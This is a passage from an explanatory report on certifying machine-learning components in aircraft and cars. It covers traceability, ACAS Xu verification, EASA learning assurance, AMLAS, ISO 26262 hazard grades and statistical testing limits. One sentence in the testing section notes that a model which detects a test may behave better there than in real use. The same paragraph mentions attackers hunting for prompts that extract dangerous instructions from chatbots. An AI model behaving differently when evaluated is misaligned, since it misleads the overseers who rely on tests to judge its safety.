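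The code is also easy to trace, because each line carries out a written instruction to multiply, add or compare. But the coverage and traceability records describe only the code that runs the network, and the network's behaviour depends on its weights. If a developer replaced all the weights with random numbers, the network would be useless, but the records would stay the same.

Writing requirements for the weights doesn't work either. A high-level requirement for a camera system can specify that it must find a paved runway from 5 kilometres away in daylight. A low-level requirement would have to specify which arrangements of pixels are runways. Two long edges that converge towards the horizon aren't enough, because a motorway has those too and snow can hide the edges of a real runway. As with defects in stents, engineers train a model because they can't write a complete description. *Finding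 Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility as an example of a problem that conventional engineering can't readily solve.

SAE International and EUROCAE are the American and European bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards. Their committee's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the low-level design of a trained model as the work of a machine and "not directly traceable to functional needs". EASA (2026) is milder, telling other regulators that the behaviour of such systems may be difficult to describe fully by the usual method of breaking requirements down into more detailed ones.

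A runway detector with fixed weights normally gives repeatable answers, but engineers still can't trace its weights to requirements, because no document specifies what it will do with the next image. Non-determinism is therefore a poor explanation of the problem for most aviation uses. Zietsman nevertheless argues that traceability fails because AI systems are non-deterministic, and *WG-114*, the home page of EUROCAE's AI working group, describes them as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

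Researchers have tried to adapt structural coverage to neural networks. In 2017, *DeepXplore* proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. In 2018, Sun, Huang and Kroening adapted MC/DC in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, checking how neurons in one layer affect those in the next. But when Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests to raise neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), the tests found fewer defects, looked less like natural images, and pushed the network towards particular answers.

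A line of code usually has one job, which a reviewer can compare with a requirement, but a neuron can contribute to many different answers, so activating it once reveals little about whether any of them is right. A developer can therefore achieve full structural coverage of a trained model and still learn almost nothing about what the model will do.

### ACAS Xu, where a specification existed

Mathematical proof can sometimes do better than testing. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers originally used a very large lookup table rather than a neural network. To build the table, they modelled encounters between two aircraft and calculated the expected penalty for each possible manoeuvre in each situation. The system looks up the current situation and recommends the best of five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right,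 or no turn.

The collision-avoidance table took up about 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to imitate the table, which cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000. A later version used 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs. The choice of network depends on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height.

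Engineers can compare the networks with the table at every point in the table, but there are infinitely many situations between those points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) addressed these with *Reluplex*, a program that searches for violations of a stated rule. One rule required the network to advise a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex looks for any combination of distance, angles and speeds within that description for which the network advises something else. If no such combination exists, the rule holds for the whole region, including situations that nobody tested.

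The search is possible because each neuron is either on and passes its sum along, or off and outputs zero. For a given set of on neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can determine whether any input breaks the rule. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to try. But within a limited region of inputs, many neurons can only be on or only be off, so Reluplex can skip most of the combinations.

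The strong-right rule held for the network that Katz and colleagues checked. Another network violated a rule about when it could change its earlier advice. A few searches ran out of time, and some successful proofs took more than a day.

These results are much stronger than testing can give, but they can fail in practice. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) showed that a network can break a rule that a verifier has supposedly proved, because computers round their numbers and the proof may not account for the rounding correctly. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour and colleagues, 2021) proposed the more cautious approach of keeping part of the original table on board, for use in regions where engineers could not show that the networks' advice was acceptable.

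ACAS Xu is unusual because the table already defined the right answers, and the network only had to store them in less memory. A runway detector has no such table. Its input is also far larger, since a one-megapixel colour photograph contains three million numbers, and nobody can define mathematically which photographs show a runway. Engineers can still prove limited facts, for example that no small change in brightness will alter the answer for one particular photograph, but such a proof doesn't cover a different runway photographed in the rain. Newer solvers are much faster than Reluplex, but the main obstacle is the lack of a rule for them to check.

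### Learning assurance

EASA's answer is to control how a model learns. This approach, called learning assurance, grew out of two joint studies with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up developing a camera system to spot other aircraft. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes learning assurance as an addition to the traditional assurance process. EASA drew on both studies for its first guidance on machine learning, released for consultation in April 2021, according to its *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*.

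Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right side runs up through tests of larger and larger parts of the system. EASA's 2024 concept paper extends the V into a W because a trained model goes through development twice. Developers first train and check the model on ordinary computers, then turn it into software or hardware for the aircraft and check it again.

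For the runway detector, the process might go like this:

1. The team writes down the operating conditions, such as daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres, paved runways and a range of distances. Engineers call this the operational design domain.
2. It sets requirements for the data. With 3 light levels, 4 kinds of weather, 3 runway surfaces and 5 distance bands there are 180 combinations, and 100 photographs of each would make 18,000.
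3. It sets requirements for the training, including the structure of the network, the penalty for errors and the accuracy needed, and records what it did.
4. It trains the model and tests it on photographs that played no part in training.
5. It converts the model for the aircraft's computer, perhaps by storing each weight with 8 bits instead of 32, and repeats the tests to see whether the conversion changed any answers.
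6. It checks the data and the training records independently, and tests the finished system against the original requirements.

This process preserves much of traceability. The team can trace the requirement to work on wet runways to a set of photographs and a test result. It can also trace backwards from the photographs and find that 500 of them show grass airstrips, which no requirement mentions. According to the Daedalean study, as Zietsman quotes it, the link between requirements and implementation becomes "statistical rather than deterministic".

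But tracing backwards no longer finds unwanted functions. If every runway in the photographs has its lights on, the model may learn to recognize runways by their lights. It could then miss an unlit runway, even with complete records and excellent test results. A reviewer of ordinary code might notice a line that checks for lights, but a network has no such line. The list of 180 combinations helps only if someone thought to include lighting.

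Traceability therefore transfers with changes, and only in part. Developers can still trace requirements to data, training records and tests, but not to the parts of the model that satisfy them. EASA has funded research into how to judge whether data are complete and representative, which suggests that even the part that transfers is not yet routine.

### AMLAS and the argument for safety

Records don't show that a model is safe unless someone explains how they support that conclusion. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is a method for producing this explanation. The explanation forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety, also calls for such an argument.

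*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes the six stages of AMLAS. A team defines what the component must do for the system to be safe, translates this into requirements for the model, sets requirements for the data, trains the model, verifies it, and tests it inside the complete system. Each stage ends with a claim and the evidence for it, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails.

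The data requirements cover four properties:

- **Relevance:** the data match the place where the system will operate. Imrie and colleagues suggest collecting images with the same model of camera that the finished system will use.
- **Accuracy:** the labels are right. For a skin-cancer classifier, at least three experts might check every image.
- **Balance:** the data are suitably distributed, so that a weather model trained for the whole year has roughly as many samples from each month.
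- **Completeness:** the data cover all the conditions of use, such as day and night for an outdoor security camera.

These requirements are specific enough for a reviewer to check, which makes AMLAS more useful than a general instruction to use good data. The team must also write a report justifying why its data requirements are sufficient. The argument is most likely to be weak in this report, because it depends on people knowing which differences affect the model. AMLAS also assumes that the safety requirements from the wider system are correct, much as DO-178C does.

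The original method covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues adapt it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal. There is no fixed dataset to inspect, so the team reviews the plans for training, testing and verification, along with any simulator, which must behave like the real world and cover the conditions of use.

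One paper gives the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that must have a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching its destination before its energy runs out, and must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. A third requirement is that it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably means a collision risk of at most 10%, but it could also mean a 10% chance of avoiding collisions. The example is only an illustration, and its targets are far looser than any in aviation, but it shows that even safety specialists find it difficult to write a clear requirement, and later evidence cannot make up for an unclear one.

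### What the aviation drafts leave out

Aviation has no finished general standard for certifying trained components. The two main documents are drafts, and both cover less than their titles suggest.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a rulemaking proposal covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA says the proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. As with machinery, those requirements have to be applied to aircraft through the sector's own law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

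EASA sorts AI by its relationship with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. EASA's proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. It includes supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A blog summary, 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, adds that the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in use.

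A concept paper that EASA (2026) released for comment in June explores Level 3 and reinforcement learning, but it is guidance and only a proposed issue.

The other document is the joint industry standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

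The August 2025 draft covers only supervised models that stay fixed after training. It also goes no higher than level C, so developers can't use it for software whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. DO-178C requires only statement coverage at level C, so the committee doesn't have to find a substitute for MC/DC. The draft excludes security and human factors, and a report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

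Within those limits, the draft treats the model and the data processing it needs as a single "machine learning constituent". Requirements trace down to the constituent as they would to any other part, and inside it the developer follows a process for data and training. This is a sensible way to fit a trained model into the existing rules without rewriting them.

The committee's slides don't fully settle what a correct model is. They call a deployed model either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", but they also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. If the runway detector's threshold were 99%, a model could count as correct while missing one runway in a hundred. The rest of the aircraft would have to make those misses harmless, perhaps by comparing the detector's output with satellite navigation or by leaving the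 landing to the pilot.

A company with a new design doesn't have to wait for either document, because a regulator can write a special condition for features that the existing rules don't cover. For example, *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, records EASA's view that a special condition was necessary because the specifications for small aircraft did not adequately cover the explainability of AI or its ethical assessment.

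## Do hazard ratings and safety integrity levels work for trained components?

Carmakers rate each hazard that an electronic function could cause, and the rating determines how rigorously engineers must develop the function. Rating hazards still makes sense when the function contains a trained model, because the ratings describe the possible accident, not the software. But a high rating requires methods that prevent or contain faults, and a trained model can miss a pedestrian even when nothing is faulty.

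### How a hazard gets its grade

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the ways a function could malfunction and the driving situations in which that would matter. They then score each combination for severity, exposure and controllability, using the classes that Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set out:

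| Score | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

To rate exposure, engineers assume the fault has happened and estimate how often the car is in a driving situation where the fault could hurt people.

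Suppose a fault makes a car brake hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind. The crash could kill (S3), people often drive on motorways (E4), and neither driver can do much about it (C3). These ratings give D, the highest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). If the function were active only while towing a trailer, which most drivers rarely do, exposure might fall to E2 and the ASIL to B.

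The official table gives the same grades as adding the scores for severity, exposure and controllability. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. Of the 36 possible combinations, one gets a D and 18 get QM. Because a single point can change the grade, two teams who disagree about whether a driver could cope may have different development plans.

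A higher grade brings stricter requirements. At ASIL D, random hardware faults must cause the hazard less than once per 100 million operating hours, a tenth of the rate allowed for B or C. At least 99% of hardware faults must also either do no harm on their own or trigger a built-in safeguard, compared with 90% for B.

As in aviation, software has no target failure rate. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* explains that the grade instead determines whether the standard is neutral about a development activity, recommends it or highly recommends it. Developers who skip a highly recommended activity are expected to justify this to an assessor. ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC, the coverage measure that aviation requires at level A, only for ASIL D.

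### A missed pedestrian with nothing broken

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a simulated car that turned a corner into low sun. Glare overwhelmed the camera for about a second and a half. During that time, the car's neural network missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, although the system had been tracking the same person before the turn. No component had failed, so there was no malfunction to grade under ISO 26262.

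A carmaker could still rate the hazard of a driverless car failing to brake for a pedestrian in town. It would score S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL D. That rating correctly marks the function as critical, but the work required at ASIL D would do little to prevent the failure. Better hardware would run the same network more reliably, and MC/DC testing would exercise the code that runs the network without showing what the network had learned.

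The scores also become less reliable. A brake valve is about as likely to stick on a bright day as on a dull one, so engineers can consider the fault and the driving situation separately. But a pedestrian detector is most likely to fail in glare, fog or darkness, which is also when a human driver is least able to notice the pedestrian and take over. A team that scores controllability for average conditions will therefore underestimate the hazard.

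Hazard rating needs changes to work for trained components, because engineers have to treat the conditions that cause model errors as separate driving situations. The resulting safety integrity level still works for choosing how to develop the surrounding hardware and ordinary code, but not the trained component itself.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The car industry wrote ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), for hazards that arise without a fault. It covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who falls asleep while a driver-assistance system steers.

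The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups. For a pedestrian detector they might look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian in a light coat at noon, whom the detector finds in tests | A pedestrian against low sun, whom the detector misses in tests |
| **Unknown** | An untested scene in which the detector would work | An untested scene in which the detector would fail |

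Engineers reduce the known unsafe group by changing the design, for example by adding a radar or preventing the system from operating in fog. They reduce the unknown unsafe group by searching for failures on roads, on test tracks and in simulation. Each failure they find moves into the known group, where they can work on it. Nobody can count the undiscovered failures, so the maker has to estimate their risk statistically.

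This approach suits trained components better than ISO 26262 does, because it doesn't need to start from a fault. But blind spots are harder to find in a network than in conventional software, because engineers can't find them by reading the network's code and have to test for them.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm show how the two standards can conflict over one function. Their example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A trained component mistakes a similar nearby road for the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then leaves its lane and hits something.

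Under ISO 26262, the team scored this hazard S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, which gives a rating of QM. They recorded the hazard as not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for using the system on the right road. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard needed further assessment because its severity and controllability scores were both above zero. The ISO 21448 result is better, since a driver who trusts the car's offer has no particular reason to doubt it. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that the remaining risk was too high and did not calculate it, so the example shows a gap in the rules but does not measure the danger.

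ISO 21448 lets the maker decide how much risk is acceptable. It offers principles, such as being at least as safe as existing systems or reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, and the maker turns these into a number. Abbaspour and colleagues use the example of one undesired event per million kilometres.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which is more provisional than a full standard. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the three documents by the question each one covers. ISO 26262 covers whether engineers have implemented the specified function correctly, ISO 21448 covers whether that function is safe enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers whether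 people can trust the AI's decisions.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a self-driving car with a camera and a network that finds road signs. Hawkins first defines the network's inputs, including the roads and weather the car will encounter and the size and quality of the images. Ordinary software can reject images that are too dark or noisy and trigger a safe response, so the network doesn't have to handle them.

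Next come the permitted errors. Hawkins doesn't give the detector an ASIL. The car's designers convert a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles into the first limit below. The other two limits come from separate analyses of false detections and of signs placed in the wrong position:

- The network must correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
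- It must avoid reporting a stop sign that isn't there, with what appears to be a limit of 1% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These limits are measurable, which makes them more useful for a network than a list of coding practices. But a network could meet the 95% figure and still miss some signs completely. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, so a camera taking 30 frames a second would capture about 173 frames. Missing nine scattered frames would be harmless. But a detector that found 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never found the other would also score 95%, and the car could drive past one stop sign in twenty. The requirement also needs a limit on how often the network misses a sign completely.

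Abbaspour and colleagues have a similar problem with their road detector. They require at least 99% of classifications to be correct and no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the detector classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, so the 99% requirement alone would allow 1,800 errors instead of one.

Hawkins then sets requirements for the data, using the same four properties as AMLAS. The example starts with about 52,000 images from German roads, although the car is for Britain. The team removes signs that Britain doesn't use, checks that the original camera is comparable with the car's, and adds artificial rain because too few images show heavy rain. Six features, including rain, fog and damage to the sign, have 1,728 possible combinations. Combined with the original 43 kinds of sign, they produce 74,304 cases, more than the number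 of images. Some of these cases can't occur, and the team merges the rarer kinds of sign, but the calculation shows how quickly a requirement for complete data becomes difficult to meet.

People who did not develop the network create the final test images, which include combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen network keeps its required accuracy up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins suggests that the designers could restrict the car to lighter fog if that isn't enough.

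Each stage adds claims and evidence to an assurance argument that the detector meets its safety requirements. Hawkins's example ends with testing, but the specification itself, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also covers monitoring in use, with sections on collecting data from the road, evaluating new risks, and retraining and reapproving the system.

In the introduction to its document, ISO acknowledges that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" needed to make the remaining risk from AI acceptably low. It attributes this to the wide range of applications and the speed at which the technology is changing. This leaves open the possibility that a careful process can produce a safe system, even though ISO couldn't specify such a process in advance for everyone.

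An engineer working to ISO 26262 can look up which methods the standard recommends for each grade. ISO/PAS 8800 instead relies on an argument written for each project. This is still a large concession, because two companies could follow ISO/PAS 8800 and reach very different levels of safety. Much depends on whether an independent reviewer understands the system well enough to reject a weak argument.

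More guidance may follow, as the German standards body DIN has a project page, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, that lists an ISO technical report begun in June 2026. Joyce and colleagues recommend ISO PAS 8800 to other industries as an interim solution, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats compliance as proof of safety.

### Pairing a network with a checker

ISO 26262 also allows ASIL decomposition, which seems well suited to AI. Engineers divide a requirement between two independent components, either of which can prevent the hazard alone. The two components' grades must add up to the original grade, counting QM as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4. A D requirement can therefore become B plus B, C plus A, or D plus QM. The last option is attractive for a trained component because the network can stay at QM while engineers build a simple checker to ASIL D.

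Yang and Wang propose pairing a network responsible for an ASIL D function with a checker built to a lower grade, such as B. But the two grades must add up to D, so with a B checker the network must also meet B, which brings back the original problem.

Checkers work best when they can measure the danger directly. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. A bad estimate could lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, a runaway heating reaction. A conventional program monitors voltage and temperature and blocks the network's output before this can happen. The program only has to recognise dangerous readings, so it doesn't need to estimate the charge.

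Even here, Skoglund and colleagues warn that the monitor must be able to intervene for every type of network failure. Otherwise some of the safety requirements still apply to the network, as they do in their example. The network and the monitor both use voltage and temperature, so one broken sensor could cause errors in both. When they deliberately corrupted the network's inputs, errors in voltage affected its estimates most. They left testing the monitor for later work.

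A pedestrian detector is much harder to check. Yang and Wang's checker requires anything classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The network failed in 31 of 100 difficult simulated scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the checker caught 29 of those failures. It missed the other two because it relies on the network's own labels, and the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

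Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A simulator can apply that rule because it has a record of which objects are pedestrians, but a car on the road relies on the network to identify them. The figure of 29 out of 31 probably also overstates the checker's performance, because Yang and Wang measured the network's failures against the same rule that the checker enforces.

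A second network could provide a separate opinion, but its mistakes may not be independent. Suppose two networks each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in a million. Now suppose that all the misses occur among the 1% of pedestrians who are hardest to see, and that each network misses 10% of those. Each network's overall rate is still 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But the rate at which both fail is

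0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000, which is 100 times worse than the first estimate. This calculation still assumes that the networks fail independently among the difficult cases. If they learned from similar photographs, they might miss exactly the same people, and the second network would add nothing.

A different kind of sensor helps more than a second network of the same kind. Radar works in the dark, and a radar checker can stop the car for a solid object without deciding whether it is a person. But it must not brake for every metal sign beside the road, and making it more selective makes it more complicated. Yang and Wang had no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but they calculate that this is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%, and braking unnecessarily that often would be dangerous.

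Decomposition therefore transfers unchanged when a simple measurement can reveal the danger, as with an overheating battery, but fails when the checker has to recognise the same things as the network from the same information.

### Leveson's case against grades

Some engineers think grading was a poor method even before AI. Nancy Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, argues that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, often incomplete ones. Rigorous development helps programmers implement the requirements they receive, but it doesn't supply the missing ones. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, explicitly apply this criticism to safety integrity levels.

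Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics, supports her argument with a study of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment rated the loss of flight information on the crew's displays as catastrophic but improbable, and relied on duplicate hardware and rigorous software development to prevent it. Her team found realistic ways it could happen, as well as dangerous situations in which no component had failed. In another case, involving a naval vessel, the official assessment was accepted over her team's analysis, and the ship hit a nuclear submarine within two months of entering service. Leveson writes that the accident resembled a scenario her team had identified.

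She calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from the inventor of the competing method. It is also unclear how many other scenarios the team listed for the ship, and a long enough list will probably include something that resembles the next accident. The Black Hawk comparison is more persuasive because it shows specific omissions that other engineers can check.

Her alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, start from the idea that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components that all work. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. For every command, they look for four kinds of unsafe control action, which Leveson, in *Applying Systems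 Thinking to Safety Requirements*, also describes. For automatic braking, these might be:

- The car doesn't brake when a pedestrian is in its path.
- It brakes when the road is clear and a lorry is close behind.
- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brakes before it has stopped.

Finally, the analysts work out how each one could happen. For example, the car might fail to brake because its network has labelled a pedestrian as a statue and the braking software ignores statues. That explanation leads to a useful requirement that the car brake for any solid object in its path, whatever its label. A failure-based analysis could easily miss this cause, because nothing is broken and the braking software did what its programmers intended.

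STPA therefore transfers well to systems that contain trained components, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example of it. But STPA can't show how often the network will mislabel a pedestrian, or whether the finished car is safe enough to sell.

Defenders of graded rigour can reply that Leveson expects too much of the grades. Graydon says one purpose of the grades is to state how much confidence a component needs, and a company with limited time has to decide where to spend it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) also expects the independence of checking to vary with how critical a requirement is. There is also evidence that the work the grades call for is useful. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, considers evidence that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, is effective and discusses possible explanations. Leveson herself co-wrote the satellite study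 in which MC/DC tests found important errors that ordinary testing had missed.

If rigorous development has made coding errors rare, most of the remaining accidents will come from flawed requirements, as Leveson observes. Her figures would then be evidence that rigour doesn't prevent flawed requirements, but not that it is useless. STPA and graded rigour work well together for conventional software, because STPA improves the requirements and graded rigour helps programmers meet them.

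Matching rigour to a hazard rating is less useful for a trained component, because nobody can write complete requirements for the network. The rating can still determine how many independent testers examine the network, how much data they collect and how much its checker must differ from it. But a buyer who saw an ASIL D label on a pedestrian detector would know only how much care the detector needed, not how many pedestrians it misses.

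## How much testing would show that a learning system is safe enough?

Testing can show that a failure is uncommon, but showing that it is extremely rare takes more tests than most developers can run. A short formula gives the minimum number, regardless of how the product works inside. This makes statistical testing attractive for trained components, because nobody has to trace their parameters to requirements.

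### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The probability that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

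p ≈ 3 / n.

By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure, which agrees with the 299 trials that device makers run on inspection equipment. The true rate may be much lower.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one every 92 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover three times that distance, about 275 million miles, without a death. This would take 12.5 years with 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

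Measuring the death rate is harder still. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 people would die. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

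Aviation has a far stricter target. To show that catastrophic failures occur no more than once per billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without one, or more than 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) makes this argument, and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) reaches the same conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini added that if the only evidence about a system is 1,000 hours without failure, it has about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Their argument supports DO-178C's choice to control how developers write software, because testing could not demonstrate the required failure rate.

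A chatbot that answers 10,000 test prompts without a dangerous reply could still give one three times in 10,000, or 300,000 times in a billion uses. Developers can run test prompts much faster than carmakers can drive test miles. But to show that a chatbot would give no more than 1,000 dangerous replies in a billion uses, they would need 3 million tests without one, and someone or something has to judge every answer. If the judge misses half the dangerous replies, the upper limit doubles.

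### New cities, hostile users and software updates

The rule of three holds only if the test inputs come from real use, the trials are independent and the product stays the same. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini's defence of the RAND result. Strigini thought the result was right for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident, but noted that it assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used".

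Moving to a new city changes the way a car is used. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared the crash rate of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, with that of human drivers in four US cities. It found that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. A company that had tested only in Phoenix would have overestimated the reduction in San Francisco. None of Waymo's main cities gets much snow, so its record there is little evidence of how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

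Hostile users deliberately choose inputs that make the system fail. Suppose that one prompt in 10 million gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot. Random tests would probably miss it, but attackers search for such prompts and can publish any they find for thousands of people to copy. The failure rate then depends on how many people copy the prompt, which tests with ordinary prompts can't measure. A model that detects a test may also behave better in it than in real use.

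Trials are not independent when they share a cause. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on Highway 101. If the cars had the same weakness, this was closer to one trial than to three. The same applies to trials without a failure. If a chatbot's 10,000 test prompts are 100 questions, each worded in 100 ways, they may be worth little more than 100 independent trials, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.03% to about 3%.

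A software update can make earlier tests irrelevant. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because they could drive past stopped school buses. The recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (CarComplaints.com). The starting date suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, millions of earlier miles could not have revealed it. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials returns to zero after every update. Discarding all earlier evidence would be excessive after a small repair, but someone has to justify keeping it, which is hard when retraining can change any of a model's answers.

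### Using prior evidence

Assessors usually know more about a product than its test results. They may have studied its design, its earlier versions and its performance in simulation. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with test results. However, the ordinary version requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to state only the prior beliefs that their evidence supports, not a full set of prior probabilities. For example, they might state that they are 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The method then uses the least favourable set of prior probabilities that fits this statement.

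For a clean record, the least favourable case is easy to find. Let b be the human death rate per mile and n the number of miles driven without a death. The method puts the 90% at b/10, the worst rate that still fits the assessors' statement. It puts the other 10% just above b, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a safe one. The confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers is then

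0.9e^(−0.1nb) / (0.9e^(−0.1nb) + 0.1e^(−nb)).

With 90% prior confidence, this method reaches 95% after about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. But if the assessors start with only 50% confidence, they need about 300 million miles, more than the rule of three requires. The saving comes almost entirely from the prior confidence, so the method is only as reliable as the evidence for the 90% figure. Such evidence is scarce for a new kind of trained model.

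The method is still useful because assessors have to state their assumption and can see how much depends on it. Salako and Muhammad describe several extensions. In one, called confidence bootstrapping, a company starts with a limited deployment and expands in stages, as safe operation at each stage supports a prediction about the next. Another lets assessors reuse evidence after a software update if they can argue that the update improved the product. Other work with the method has found cases where road testing still can't demonstrate the desired reliability.

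The records also have to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad describe a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions about whether to intervene, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", all four could have been missed dangers. Even a detailed log can be hard to interpret. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, and analysts have to simulate what the car would have done without the intervention.

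### BMW's test targets

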